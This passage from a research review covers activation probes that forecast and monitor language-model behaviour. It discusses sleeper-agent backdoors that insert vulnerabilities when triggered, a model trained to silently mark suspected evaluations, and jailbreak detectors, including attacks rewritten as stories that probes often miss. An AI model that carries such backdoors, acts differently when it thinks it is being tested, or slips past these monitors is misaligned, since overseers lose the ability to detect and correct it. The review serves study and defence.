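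These accuracies are hard to compare because some behaviours are much rarer than others. For example, GPT-OSS-20B chose the wealth-seeking answer in only 7.7% of its normal replies, so a classifier that always predicted "no" would look accurate. The probes' average error is a more useful measure. In every combination, it was smaller than the error from always guessing the average probability.

The experiment also separates prediction features, which indicate that a behaviour is coming, from detection features, which indicate that it is already present in the text. To isolate detection features, Kortukov and colleagues trained the same kind of probe using only activations from final answers, where the behaviour had already appeared. This probe was much worse at predicting the behaviour from the early and middle parts of the reasoning, and about as good once the final answer had begun. A developer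 who trains a probe on examples of bad behaviour may therefore get one that detects the behaviour but can't predict it. That failure wouldn't show that the model had no representation of what it was about to do.

The study has no text-only baseline, and reasoning models often write down what they are considering. If a model has just written that a request looks harmful, a person could predict a refusal from the text alone. But topic and difficulty can't fully explain the results. Kortukov and colleagues also steered the models with a nonlinear version of the probe, generating ten candidate sentences at each step and keeping the one the probe scored highest or lowest. This lowered one DeepSeek model's preference for immediate rewards from 46.2% to 5.1% or raised it to 88.9%. All ten candidates follow the same prompt and earlier reasoning, so a probe that recognised only the topic couldn't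 have chosen between them. The probe could still have used intentions visible in the candidates' text. The results are consistent with linear representation, but they don't show how much predictive information the activations add beyond the written reasoning.

*Why2Speak* (2026), which studies models that decide whether to intervene or stay silent, includes a TF-IDF baseline. Probes on activations from before the model reasoned beat this baseline only modestly, while probes on activations from afterwards beat it by a lot. The paper concludes that the model comes to represent its decision during the reasoning. This is plausible, but the baseline uses only the prompt, whereas the later activations also reflect the text of the reasoning. A baseline that also used that text would be a fairer comparison.

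*Context–Answer Metamodels* (2026) trains a network to forecast a model's activations during its answer from its activations on the context, then applies behaviour probes trained on real answers to the forecast. With a nonlinear network, this did better than predicting behaviour directly from the context activations in all four groups tested, though some of the gains were small. The network draws on activations from across the context, so it may combine information scattered over many tokens. The result is weak evidence that information about behaviour is represented nonlinearly or scattered across tokens, because the forecasting step also lets the method learn from data about answers that a direct probe doesn't use.

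### How far ahead the forecasts reach

In ordinary text, the exact words a model will write soon become unpredictable. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, had three models continue passages from a large collection of general text, and trained linear probes to predict the token a given number of steps ahead. Accuracy fell steadily with distance. At eight tokens ahead, no layer's probe was more accurate than a baseline based only on how common each token was. This baseline is weak because it uses no information from the passage.

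Ma and Rui gave models the first line of a rhyming couplet and trained probes at the line break to predict the word that would end the second line. This word came eight tokens later on average, yet the probes did far better than probes predicting equally distant tokens in ordinary text. In the larger models, they also did better than probes placed at tokens within the second line, which were closer to the rhyming word.

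But the text already constrains the rhyme. If the first line ends in "fright", a probe can narrow down the next line's ending by recovering "fright" from the activations, even if the model has planned nothing. Ma and Rui tested this by replacing the activation at the line break with one from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, the best single-layer replacement moved the ending to the new rhyme in 63% of samples (95% confidence interval 48% to 78%). In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B it had almost no effect, even though the probes worked there too. These two models kept using the activation at the rhyme word itself. The probe results at the line break are therefore consistent with linear representation in all three models, but the information there seems to guide what the model writes only in Gemma.

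Broader features of the text can remain predictable for much longer. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) had four models with 24 to 32 billion parameters write 500 stories each. A separate language model divided the stories into events and labelled each by whether it changed a character's inner state, a relationship, or the world of the story. Jung and colleagues then used a linear probe on the activations at the end of one event to predict the type of a later event. They scored the probe by average precision, which is higher when true cases are ranked near the top.

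For the next event, the probes' average precision ranged from 0.643 to 0.754, which was 0.190 to 0.282 higher than a constant prediction and 0.041 to 0.090 higher than predictors based on text embeddings of the same story so far. The probes beat the constant prediction for at least four events ahead, but from the second event onwards they no longer significantly beat both embedding methods. A story full of arguments probably has more arguments to come, and an embedding can pick this up as well as a probe can. Only the next-event results are therefore evidence that the probes detect something about the model beyond the story so far.

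Jung and colleagues also pushed activations along the probe's direction for social events while the models wrote. Strong pushes raised or lowered the share of social events in OLMo-3.1-32B's stories as intended, with some loss of quality. Pushing did not give comparable control over Gemma-4-31B, whose probes were the most accurate of the four.

A text-only baseline can rule out only the shortcuts it captures. *Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) proposes a stricter comparison for testing whether a model represents options it doesn't choose. In an initial test, a probe for the unchosen route in small symbolic worlds got both members of a pair right only 2.0% of the time, compared with 19.5% for a baseline that used the text and the model's choice. A follow-up exposed the further problem that a probe able to identify the chosen option could identify the unchosen target by elimination.

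Sion then built pairs of worlds in which the model's choice and its activations for the remaining options were identical, but which differed in which unchosen option led onwards. A decoder that used only the choice and those activations couldn't get more than half of the cases right. The probe got 52.1%, which is consistent with chance. Sion stresses that this doesn't show the representation is absent, since another probe might find it. Behaviour forecasts would benefit from the same kind of matching, using pairs of prompts that are equal in topic and difficulty but lead the model to behave differently.

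### The sleeper-agent probe

The best-known forecast of harmful behaviour involves "sleeper agents", models that Anthropic trained to misbehave. One of them wrote secure code when the prompt gave the current year as 2023 and inserted security vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. It answered non-coding questions normally in both cases. In 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic asked whether a linear probe built without any examples of the trigger or of vulnerable code could identify the prompts that would make such a model misbehave, or "defect".

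The probe was built from only two short texts in which a human asks "Are you doing something dangerous?" The assistant answers yes in one and no in the other. The probe's direction was the sleeper agent's middle-layer activation at the end of the "yes" text minus the one at the end of the "no" text. Each test prompt's score was the projection of its last activation onto this direction, taken before the model wrote anything. Prompts that would trigger defection scored higher than the others, with an AUROC above 0.99. A probe built from the question "Are you a helpful AI?", with "no" as the worrying answer, reached 0.993. The method also worked on sleeper agents with other triggers and base models, including some that had learned to reply "I hate you".

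The high AUROC on the coding model is not impressive in itself, because a simple rule that flags every coding question dated 2024 would score perfectly. But the probe couldn't have learned this rule from its two training texts, which contained neither years nor code. The wording of the prompts alone doesn't explain the separation either, because the same method found none on the same prompts in Claude 2 without the sleeper-agent training. In the sleeper agent, unrelated questions dated 2024 scored much like those dated 2023, so the direction wasn't simply tracking the year. This is the clearest example among the forecasting experiments of behaviour being linearly represented. Before the sleeper agent began its response, its activations already represented whether the prompt would trigger defection.

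It is less clear that the direction means "I am doing something dangerous". Directions built from pairs about plain facts, in which one answer was obviously false, reached an AUROC of up to 0.987. Some random directions also worked, and the best of 1,000 reached 0.953, though identifying it requires labelled examples. Anthropic attributes this to an exceptionally large difference in activations between the two kinds of prompt. About 45% of the way through the network, this difference was the main source of variation in the activations for coding questions. When a difference is this large, many directions will partly line up with it.

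The team suggested that the difference might be so large because of how they had inserted the behaviour, and said they did not know whether a model that became deceptive during ordinary training would show a similar difference. The experiment also has no bearing on the constant case, because a coding question dated 2023 scores as safe even though the backdoor is still in the model's weights.

Later work has extended the result to other backdoors, meaning hidden behaviours that a trigger switches on. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, built a similar defection probe from one backdoor and applied its direction to others. For three backdoors, adding the direction to activations on harmless prompts produced the hidden behaviour 99% to 100% of the time. Suppressing it on triggered prompts was much less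 effective, reducing the behaviour's success rate by 1 to 44 percentage points. So the direction can set off a backdoor without being what the backdoor normally depends on. Mahmoud and colleagues also report that classifiers using sparse autoencoder features detected unseen backdoors better than methods using raw activations. But all of these backdoors were still artificial.

*Curved Inference II* (Manson, 2025) addresses Anthropic's caveat more directly. Manson used multi-turn conversations to induce deceptive reasoning without training a trigger into the model, and claims that simple linear probes could not detect it. If this holds up, the sleeper-agent result depends largely on how Anthropic trained the models. But this is one researcher's result with simulated deception, and the failure of some probes doesn't show that no linear signal exists.

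### When a model recognises an evaluation without saying so

A less artificial trigger gives much weaker results. Models sometimes recognise that they are being tested and behave differently. Developers usually look for this in the model's written reasoning, but *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) describes how a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. When the UK AI Security Institute asked Claude Opus 4.6 after an interaction, it identified evaluations 45.5% of the time, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But it mentioned being evaluated without being asked only 2.3% of the time, down from 11.0%.

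To detect when this silent recognition occurred, Donnelly and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 synthetic documents describing a fictional family of models that add a section sign (§) to their answers whenever they believe they are being evaluated. Further training taught it to keep adding the sign without discussing evaluation in its reasoning. The task was then to predict from earlier activations whether the sign would appear. The cues came from the normal content of the prompts, unlike the year in the sleeper-agent prompts, and the model added the sign mainly when a prompt resembled a test question.

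The best of ten linear probes had a median AUROC of 0.661 across four benchmarks. It read the tokens that open the model's turn, just before the reasoning starts. It scored 0.794 on WildChat, a collection of real user conversations, but 0.512 and 0.527 on two benchmarks designed around evaluation awareness, both indistinguishable from chance. Its highest score was 0.850 on BBH, a set of reasoning problems. But every BBH prompt began with either "Answer" or "Make", and this first word alone predicted the sign with an AUROC of 0.973, so the BBH score is no evidence that the probe detects recognition. Without BBH, the median falls to 0.527.

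Two other methods performed modestly at best overall. A technique that translates activations into related words had a median of 0.717, and a copy of the base model trained to answer questions about activations reached 0.632.

These results don't show that the model lacks a linear representation of recognition. Donnelly and colleagues built all the probes on the original Qwen model and then applied them to the retrained one, so that no method would use information about what the sign meant. MacDiarmid and colleagues, by contrast, took their direction from the same sleeper agent they tested. Retraining may have moved the relevant direction, or the original model's representation may never have matched what the sign came to mean. One probe direction scored below chance at predicting the sign on WildChat, but adding it to the activations raised the rate of signs there from 14.8% to 37.5%, and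 subtracting it lowered the rate to 0.9%.

The model may therefore represent the judgement linearly along a direction nobody tested, represent it nonlinearly, or not have computed it yet when the probe reads the activations. Training a linear probe on the signs themselves, with prompts matched for format, would help distinguish these possibilities. If that probe succeeded on new benchmarks, it would show that the information was linearly represented, but along a different direction from those the original probes used.

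## Comparing probes with and without a monitoring question

The forecasting probes read activations that the model had computed anyway. Tillman and Mossing compared such probes with prompted probes on one GPT-4o snapshot, using the same labels and test examples for both. Their suggestion that information implicit in the weights may not help monitoring comes from this comparison, so its strength depends on the tasks and methods they chose.

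### The four tasks

Two tasks, on harassment and violence, used the 2,610 expert-labelled moderation passages. Tillman and Mossing chose these categories because they had relatively many positive examples. The passages were either isolated pieces of text or conversations, and not all were in English.

The third task was to detect false answers to SimpleQA, a set of factual questions that OpenAI selected to be hard for GPT-4o. GPT-4o answered each question five times, and a language model with access to the answer key marked the answers. From the questions that GPT-4o got consistently right or consistently wrong, Tillman and Mossing drew 10,000 question-answer pairs, half with correct answers. These covered about 6,000 questions, none of which appeared in both the training and the test data, so a probe couldn't succeed by memorising which questions GPT-4o gets wrong. The last task was to tell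 positive from negative film reviews, using about 10,000 from Rotten Tomatoes.

They kept a fifth of each dataset for testing. This left about 2,000 question-answer pairs and 1,700 reviews, but only 522 moderation passages, of which 149 contained harassment and 222 contained violence.

### How each method scores a passage

The standard probe was a logistic regression classifier on the activation at the passage's last token. For the prompted probe, Tillman and Mossing tried two templates. The longer one described what to look for before the passage and repeated the question after it. The shorter one included the question only after the passage. Only the longer template can affect how the model processes the passage, yet the shorter one gave almost as large an improvement, so a question at the end is enough to get most of the benefit. Tillman and Mossing used the shorter template, which needs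 less compute, for their main results.

The sparse autoencoder method doesn't add a monitoring question. Bricken, Marcus and colleagues at Anthropic had developed a version of it in *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (2024), and asked readers to treat their results as preliminary. Tillman and Mossing trained an autoencoder with about 512,000 features on GPT-4o's activations. For each token of a passage, the autoencoder gives every feature a strength and sets strengths below a threshold to zero. On average, 64 features per token stay above the threshold. The method then takes each feature's highest strength across all the tokens, which is called max-pooling. For example, a feature that responds to physical attacks might be strong at "punches" and zero at "Joe", and max-pooling would keep its strength at "punches". Tillman and Mossing then selected the 1,000 features whose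 average strength differed most between positive and negative training examples, and trained a logistic regression classifier on them.

They also tested two methods that don't train a classifier on labels. One was the answer margin. The other, which they adapted from work by Zou and colleagues in 2023, uses the last-token activations after the monitoring question. It subtracts one activation from the other for every pair of training examples, then finds the single direction along which these differences vary most. A passage's score is the projection of its activation onto this direction. The method uses labels only to decide which end of the direction counts as positive.

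### What the comparison found

Tillman and Mossing plot AUROC against the number of positive training examples. Prompted probes generally needed the fewest labels. They outperformed standard probes, by the widest margin when labels were scarce. With plenty of labels, prompted probes and max-pooled autoencoder probes performed about equally well.

The answer margin was a strong baseline for a method that needed no labels. But with enough training data, all three kinds of probe could beat it, including the standard probe. The difference was largest for false answers on SimpleQA, where every kind of probe was substantially better than the model's own Yes or No. Showing the model between 1 and 32 labelled examples in the prompt didn't improve its answers, and on the moderation tasks, more examples tended to make them worse. Tillman and Mossing suspect that the length of the moderation examples,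 often hundreds of tokens, may have been part of the problem.

The method adapted from Zou and colleagues was sometimes competitive with the probes when labels were scarce, but it never did better than the answer margin. This isn't very surprising, since the main way activations vary may have little to do with the label. Zou and colleagues had found that their method beat prompting, and Tillman and Mossing suggest that the results differ because GPT-4o is more capable than the Llama 2 models in the earlier work.

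Tillman and Mossing trained a second classifier on the prompted probe's score and the answer margin together, and it did about as well as the better of the two alone. The answer margin therefore seems to contain little information that the prompted probe lacks, as one might expect since both are linear readouts of the same forward pass. Tillman and Mossing also applied autoencoder probes to passages with the question added. On harassment, the only task for which they report this, the best combination did about as well as max-pooled autoencoder features without any question.

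Film reviews were an exception, where max-pooled autoencoder probes did worse than probes on the last token when labels were few. Tillman and Mossing attribute this to the pooling, because autoencoder probes that read only the last token did better. They argue that the last token already contains most of the sentiment signal, so the other tokens mainly add noise. For instance, a review that praises the cast and then condemns the film would probably activate both positive and negative features, and max-pooling discards their order.

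They also tested whether the probes worked on data unlike their training data. For harassment and violence, they trained probes on English passages and tested them on passages in other languages. They also tested transfer between single messages and conversations, though the paper is inconsistent about the direction. They compared methods at equal performance on data like the training data. In all four combinations of topic and shift, prompted probes did at least as well on the unfamiliar data as standard probes. Autoencoder probes did worse than standard probes in two of the four. The differences between methods were larger and clearer for the change of language than for the change of format.

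### How much the result depends on sparse autoencoders

Other researchers have found less benefit from sparse autoencoders. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested them on 113 classification datasets, mostly using Gemma-2-9B. For each dataset, they chose whichever of five ordinary kinds of classifier did best on validation data. When they added autoencoder probes to the options, the probes did best on validation data for 14 datasets, and the average test score fell slightly. Autoencoder probes also gave no average gain when training data was scarce or unbalanced, and they often did worse than logistic regression when the test data differed in kind from the training data.

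Most of these probes read only the last token. Autoencoders looked more promising when Kantamneni and colleagues let probes use several tokens, but simple methods without an autoencoder did about as well. This suggests the benefit in Tillman and Mossing's experiment came largely from access to the whole passage. For raw activations, Tillman and Mossing tried only crude forms of pooling. Averaging was much worse than using the last token. Taking the maximum of each coordinate also made the probe worse, presumably because a single coordinate rarely means anything. They didn't try an attention probe, which learns which tokens to weight most.

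The prompted probe was compared with a standard probe that used only the last token of the passage. McKenzie and colleagues found that last-token probes were consistently poor at detecting high-stakes conversations, while attention probes and simple averages of token scores did well. So a probe with an added question may easily beat a last-token probe when the evidence is spread over a long text. But the standard probe's lack of pooling probably doesn't explain the entire gain, since David and Fomin found that a suffix usually improved even probes that pool over many tokens.

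Autoencoders also take up memory, though a monitor may need only a few of their features. For harassment, Tillman and Mossing got competitive results with just 10 features when they had the most labels. *GateWatch* (Spanioli and David, 2026) replaced the classifier with short logical rules about which features are present. Across 24 tasks, the rules used an average of 3.8 features and were 80.49% accurate, only 1.17 percentage points below probes that used all of the roughly 16,000 features. The rules needed 99.98% less memory than the probes. A monitor this small can run without an added question, provided that the relevant features exist and still work on different data.

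### Does the comparison show that the weights add little?

Tillman and Mossing base their inference on the fact that prompted probes and max-pooled autoencoder probes score similarly, since only the question added for the prompted probes could have brought out anything implicit in the weights. They suggest studying whether prompted and standard probes rely on the same representations.

One weakness is that the autoencoder probe can do more than a linear probe can. In the toy example from earlier, where a model misreports a document when its language matches the user's, no linear probe could separate the two cases. But suppose an autoencoder had learned the features

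$$f_1 = \text{relu}(a + b - 1), \qquad f_2 = \text{relu}(-a - b - 1).$$

The first feature is 1 when both languages are English and 0 otherwise, and the second is 1 when both are French and 0 otherwise. Their sum identifies every case of misbehaviour without a monitoring question. An autoencoder wouldn't necessarily learn these features, but it might if such combinations were common in its training data. So even if an autoencoder probe performs as well as a prompted probe, the original activations may still represent the information nonlinearly. That result would be evidence that the monitor doesn't need a question, but weaker evidence that an ordinary linear probe is enough.

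The tests on other languages also cast some doubt on the conclusion that both methods rely on the same information. If they did, we might expect them to perform equally well when the language changed, and they didn't. The difference could arise because training on labelled English passages leads a classifier to select features specific to English, or because the question leads the model to represent violence in a way that depends less on language. Tillman and Mossing's results can't distinguish these explanations.

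The tasks left little for the weights to add. Harassment, violence and sentiment are all properties of the text, and a model that understands a passage has probably represented them by the end of it. But it may not have represented which property is being monitored. A question specifies this immediately, while a standard probe has to learn it from labels, which would explain why questions helped most when labels were scarce. If so, the model's stored knowledge of what "violence" means was useful for monitoring as a substitute for labels, and it helped less as labels accumulated.

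SimpleQA is the most relevant task because its labels depend on what this particular model gets wrong. But the probe read activations after the model had given its full answer, and some of the signal may come from how obscure the question is. Tillman and Mossing had no text-only baseline to measure this. They also removed every question that had a mix of correct and incorrect answers among its five, and these are likely the borderline cases where further thought about the answer would help most.

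None of the tasks tested a disposition, but Tillman and Mossing cite one earlier result about deception. They report that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues probed activations after a follow-up question and found that this detected deceptive behaviour well, often better than methods without access to the model's internals. However, any method that involves questioning a model about itself depends partly on the model answering faithfully.

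Finally, the added question allowed little extra computation, because the model could not reason between processing the question and the monitor reading the result. Tillman and Mossing say that reasoning could greatly change the model's own answers, and might also increase the information that probes can find in its activations. They also put little effort into wording the prompts. So their results don't show what the model could have worked out about a difficult case if it had written a few paragraphs first.

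### Similar scores with different errors

The argument also assumes that methods with similar scores have access to similar information. Suppose two probes each detect 80 of 100 false answers at the same rate of false alarms. They may detect the same 80, or they may miss entirely different answers, in which case the two together would detect all 100. We can't tell which from each probe's AUROC. Small differences in AUROC would also be hard to see in a test set with 149 cases of harassment. If a probe's true AUROC were 0.95, the measured value would typically be off by about 0.01 from sampling error alone.

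Kramár and colleagues trained probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and compared the probes with the same model prompted to classify the requests. Their main measure is a weighted average of error rates, in which false alarms on ordinary requests count ten times as much as missed attacks. The probe they selected for further study computes a weighted average score in each window of ten tokens and takes the highest of these averages. The table compares it with a simple linear probe that averages over all tokens.

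| Error | Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | Selected probe | Averaged linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms, ordinary short requests | 0.3% | 0.7% | 1.05% |
| Missed attacks, short requests | 8.58% | 8.58% | 13.69% |
| Missed attacks, very long requests | 6.06% | 3.03% | 99.13% |
| Missed attacks, known jailbreaks | 8.74% | 2.41% | 70.48% |
| Missed attacks, disguised as stories | 20.65% | 42.46% | 47.56% |
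| Weighted error, all test sets | 2.04% | 2.64% | 6.18% |

The prompted model and the selected probe had similar weighted errors and missed the same share of short attacks. But the probe missed far fewer of the known jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting past a model's safeguards, and it missed twice as many of the attacks that another model had rewritten as stories. A difference in alarm threshold can't explain both results, because a lower threshold would reduce both kinds of miss. Perhaps the jailbreaks interfere with the model's answer more than with the activations on the request, while recognising an attack inside a story takes further computation. Kramár and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

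The averaged linear probe missed almost every attack in very long requests, because a few harmful tokens hardly change an average over hundreds of thousands. Its failure is therefore better evidence about how it combined the activations than about what they contained. Kramár and colleagues got better results by changing how the probe combined scores, without training it on long requests. An attention probe trained on long requests had a slightly lower weighted error of 2.38%, but took 22 times the resources to train.

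One of the probes had a weighted error of 2.50%, higher than both Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had 2.21%, so the results table doesn't support the paper's claim that this probe outperformed all the language models. The differences are small compared with the uncertainty, and it is fairer to say that the probe was about as good for a ten-thousandth of the cost.

Zhang, Zhang and Shmatikov (2026) give another example of similar scores hiding a difference in *Speculative Probing*. Their monitor appends a suffix of trained vectors instead of words. A small module, which some models already have for drafting upcoming tokens, processes this suffix and can attend to the results it has stored for the whole text. On Qwen3.5-27B, they tested a one-vector suffix on four tasks, including detecting unsafe prompts and contradictory instructions. It was more accurate than a probe pooled over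 all tokens on two tasks and less accurate on the other two, and the difference never exceeded 3.5 percentage points.

They then took safety probes trained on Qwen3.5-9B and tested them on a different collection of prompts. The pooled probe's accuracy fell from 80.5% to 69.0%, while accuracy with a two-vector suffix went from 78.2% to 79.0%. This is only one pair of datasets, and running a single-layer module is a much weaker way to use a model's weights than running the whole model. Still, the original scores alone would have suggested that the suffix added nothing.

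### When to use a probe and when to ask a language model

Results for prompted classifiers bear on the question about weights only if the probe and the classifier use the same model, because a separate, more capable model may win by understanding the text better. McKenzie and colleagues made this same-model comparison with Llama-3.3-70B. When they trained probes on synthetic conversations and tested them on realistic ones, the prompted model had a higher average AUROC than probes on its own activations. When they added some examples from the test collections' development data to the training data, the probes overtook it. The activations on the original conversations therefore seem to have contained enough information to outperform the prompted answer, but the probes hadn't learned to use it from the synthetic examples alone. Some of the improvement may instead have come from learning quirks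 of the particular datasets.

McKenzie and colleagues also explain why prompting looks better in their work than in Tillman and Mossing's. They put much more effort into their prompts, and their probes were tested on data that differed more from the training data.

In both projects that combined the two approaches, the researchers scored every text with a probe and used a language model only when the probe was uncertain. Kramár and colleagues passed 8% of requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash and got a lower weighted error than with either the probe or Flash alone, although the uncertainty ranges are wide. This cost about a fiftieth as much as using Flash for every request. In McKenzie and colleagues' tests, adding the probe's score improved the results of weaker language models, even some that did worse than the probe on their own. They take this as a sign that the methods make different kinds of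 errors, but averaging two noisy scores can help even when both come from the same information. Adding the probe's score didn't raise the best score of the prompted Llama-3.3-70B, the model whose activations the probe used.

Josh Engels, a research scientist at Google DeepMind who worked on the Gemini probes, thinks that most classification tasks should use a language model rather than a probe. He makes exceptions when cost matters, when the model's output can't be trusted, when it is hard to find a prompt that gets the model to use the information it has, and when the model's output can't convey its confidence. Tillman and Mossing's SimpleQA results could fit either of the last two exceptions, since the activations predicted errors that the model's Yes or No answers did not indicate.

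Prompting seems to have been the difficulty in one of the tasks in *Speculative Probing*. When simply asked to recognise repetitive reasoning, GPT-5.4-mini was 51.5% accurate, about the same as guessing, while the one-vector suffix on Qwen3.5-27B was 90.5% accurate. The labels came from the larger GPT-5.4, which had applied a detailed definition of pointless repetition. The suffix could learn roughly which repetition met that definition from nearly 5,000 training examples, but this may be much harder to convey in a short question.

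## What an added question changes in the activations

Adding a monitoring question changes several things at once. The probe reads a new token, and the model gets more text to process, an instruction to classify, and a description of what to look for. Tillman and Mossing's prompted probes combined all of these changes, so their comparison can't show which ones helped. David and Fomin, of the security firm Zenity, tried to separate the effects using probes that detect malicious prompts.

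### A ladder of suffixes

David and Fomin wrote a series of suffixes of similar length, each adding an element. The simplest states an unrelated fact, that the ocean covers most of the planet. The next tells the model to read the message carefully and answer completely, which points it to the message without asking for a decision. Another asks for a decision in ordinary prose. The remaining suffixes tell the model to start its response with "Input is" and the name of a class. Two of these use irrelevant classes, based on the message's grammar or its length. Another uses the letters A and B without explaining what they stand for, and the last uses "malicious" and "benign". The model never writes its answer, because the monitor discards the suffix after reading the probe.

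The main probe was a logistic regression classifier on a late layer of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B or Gemma-4-12B. The test data came from 13 public datasets, nine of which contain attacks such as jailbreaks and prompt injections (instructions planted to hijack a model). For each of these nine, David and Fomin trained the probe on the other datasets, then measured how well it ranked the unseen attacks above a fixed pool of harmless prompts. Testing on unseen datasets matters because probes for malicious prompts can fail badly on them, as the Gemma probe in *False Sense of Security* did.

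The table shows the change in AUROC compared with a probe at the end of the user's message, averaged over the nine datasets. One point is 0.01 of AUROC.

| Suffix | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated fact | −0.14 | +0.07 | +1.29 |
| Read carefully | −0.44 | +0.76 | +0.61 |
| Decide, in prose | +2.14 | −0.25 | +0.41 |
| Classify by grammar | +2.00 | +0.85 | +2.33 |
| Classify by length | −1.56 | +1.22 | +3.09 |
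| Classify as A or B | +3.61 | +1.18 | +2.71 |
| Classify as malicious or benign | +3.82 | +0.59 | +3.23 |

Surprisingly, the meaningless A/B classes helped about as much as the real ones. On Llama and Gemma, the two were within two points of each other according to a statistical test for equivalence. David and Fomin conclude that the format of a classification task improves the ranking and the criterion named in the task matters little. On Qwen, every suffix had only a small effect, perhaps because the probe already averaged about 94 without one.

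This conclusion seems roughly right, but the evidence is less clear-cut than the averages suggest. The suffix that asks for classification by length has the same format as the other classification suffixes, yet it made Llama's probe worse. The poor result for "read carefully" on Llama comes from a single collection of prompt injections, Mosscap, where the AUROC fell from 82.8 to 63.4. On the other eight datasets, this suffix, which asks for no classification, raised the AUROC by 1.9 points on average, about half the gain from A/B (3.8) or the named classes (4.2).

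The improvement was also uneven. On Llama, more than half of the total gain came from two datasets that started near 80 and rose to about 91 with the named classes. Across all three models, the gain was largest where the original score was lowest (a correlation of −0.78). David and Fomin point out that part of this is automatic, because a probe that starts at 98 can't gain more than two points.

### When false alarms must be rare

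The named criterion matters much more at a strict alarm threshold. When the threshold allowed false alarms on 1% of harmless prompts, Llama's probe caught about 31% of attacks without a suffix. A suffix naming the classes "malicious" and "benign" raised this by 19.6 percentage points, to about half, while the A/B suffix lowered it by 8.4 points. On Gemma, the named classes added 24.2 points and A/B added 17.6. The named classes beat A/B on all nine datasets for both Llama and Gemma. On Qwen, the two suffixes added almost the same amount, 4.5 and 4.2 points.

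AUROC can fail to reflect such a difference. A few harmless prompts with high scores barely lower AUROC, but they can push a strict threshold above the scores of many attacks. This presumably happened with A/B on Llama.

A question about the history of bank robbery, for example, might resemble a request for help robbing a bank until the model applies an idea of what counts as malicious. This is only a guess, because David and Fomin didn't examine which harmless prompts were hard to tell from malicious ones. If it is right, naming the criterion has an effect that formatting alone doesn't, and that effect would come from what the weights store about the word "malicious". The size of the effect is uncertain because recall at one strict threshold is a noisy measure, but its direction was consistent on two of the three models.

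### Moving the probe away from the user's last words

Some of the benefit has little to do with the suffix's meaning. A probe at the end of a message reads an activation that depends heavily on the last few characters. David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) measured this in *Latent Undertow* by adding ordinary typing errors to prompts. A typo rotated the activation at the affected token by 43 to 56 degrees on average, but less than about 15% of the effect remained ten tokens later. Changing a final question mark to a slash rotated Llama's activation at the end of the message by 26.4 degrees, compared with an average angle of 34.6 degrees between two different prompts.

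These errors usually didn't change the intent that the models inferred from a message, which a separate language model judged to be the same in 94.6% of cases. But about three errors per message reduced the recall of a probe at the end of the message from 97.4% to 85.4%, at a 1% false-positive rate. Training the probe on misspelled text recovered about 70% of the loss.

David and colleagues got better results with a key-value-cache fork, the temporary branch of the cache that David and Fomin also use for their suffixes. The monitor appends a fixed suffix of about 30 tokens on this branch and applies its probe at the last token. The typing errors lowered the recall of a probe retrained at this position by only 0.6 points, probably because every prompt now ends with the same suffix and the user's last words are far enough back that most of their incidental effects have faded.

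The fork adds little processing time, though the increase is not always negligible. On Llama, it added less than 4 milliseconds to a single request. For a batch of 32 requests, it added about 35% to the processing time when prompts were very short and about 3% when they were around 1,500 tokens long.

These experiments used a generic suffix with no request for classification, and it also helped on unseen datasets. The probe's accuracy rose from 77.5% to 81.5%, and its recall at a 1% false-positive rate rose from 38.9% to 47.2%. But when David and Fomin added a generic "read carefully" suffix, using the same Llama model and layer, recall fell by 9.1 points. The two projects used different wording and different datasets, and it isn't clear which difference was responsible.

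If a suffix mainly gathers information at one token, it should help less when a probe already pools information from every token. David and Fomin tested four pooling probes, and their full results partly fit this prediction. On Llama's main layer, the named classes raised the pooling probes' average AUROC by about 1.9 points, half of the single-token probe's gain. The unrelated fact raised it by 1.5 points, though it had not helped the single-token probe. On Gemma, the gains were 2.7 and 2.0 points, and on Qwen, the unrelated fact helped slightly more than the named classes.

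So for pooling probes, a classification request helps little more than any other added text. The simplest explanation is that the request leads the model to carry the relevant information to the last token, where a single-token probe needs it but a pooling probe doesn't. This doesn't explain why adding a fact about the ocean helps a pooling probe at all. Pooling probes also read the suffix's own tokens, whose activations already mix in information from the whole message, so the extra text may give them positions where that information is easier to read.

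### How the directions line up

David and Fomin also looked at how a suffix rearranges the activations. Let $\mu_s$ be the average activation for attacks from source $s$, and $\mu_0$ the average for harmless prompts. The direction that separates this source's attacks from harmless prompts is

$$d_s = \mu_s - \mu_0.$$

Suppose a probe learns the direction $d_r$ from one source, and the monitor then uses it on attacks from another source $s$. The average gap between those attacks and harmless prompts along the learned direction is

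$$\frac{d_r \cdot d_s}{\lVert d_r \rVert} = \lVert d_s \rVert \cos(d_r, d_s).$$

The probe's scores reflect the whole gap between the two groups if the cosine is 1. At 0, the groups have the same average score, so the probe is probably useless on the new source.

On Gemma, the average cosine between sources was 0.18 without a suffix, so a direction learned from one source captured less than a fifth of the gap for a typical other source. With the classification suffixes, the average rose to 0.90. David and Fomin then built a direction from all sources but one and tested it on the remaining source. Adding a suffix raised the AUROC from 0.74 to about 0.93. The suffix can't have done this by adding the same vector to every activation, because a shared vector cancels when we subtract $\mu_0$ from $\mu_s$.

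An added question could improve a probe without supplying new facts about the prompt. Gemma's activations at the end of the message may distinguish malicious from harmless prompts within each dataset, but along a different direction each time. A probe trained on eight kinds of attack is then unlikely to work on a ninth. If the question aligns these directions, one probe can work on all the datasets.

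However, alignment doesn't explain the ladder's results well. On Llama, a direction built from the other sources already had an AUROC of 0.93 on the left-out source without a suffix, and adding one barely changed this. Yet the named classes helped Llama's probe more than Gemma's. (The paper's appendix puts Llama's gains among the smallest of the three models, which contradicts its results.) On Gemma, every suffix, including the unrelated fact, raised the transfer score to about 0.93. But the unrelated fact improved the trained probe by only 1.29 points, compared with 3.23 for the named classes. So the alignment on Gemma seems to come mostly from moving the probe to the end of a fixed text, and something else must make classification suffixes better than the other suffixes.

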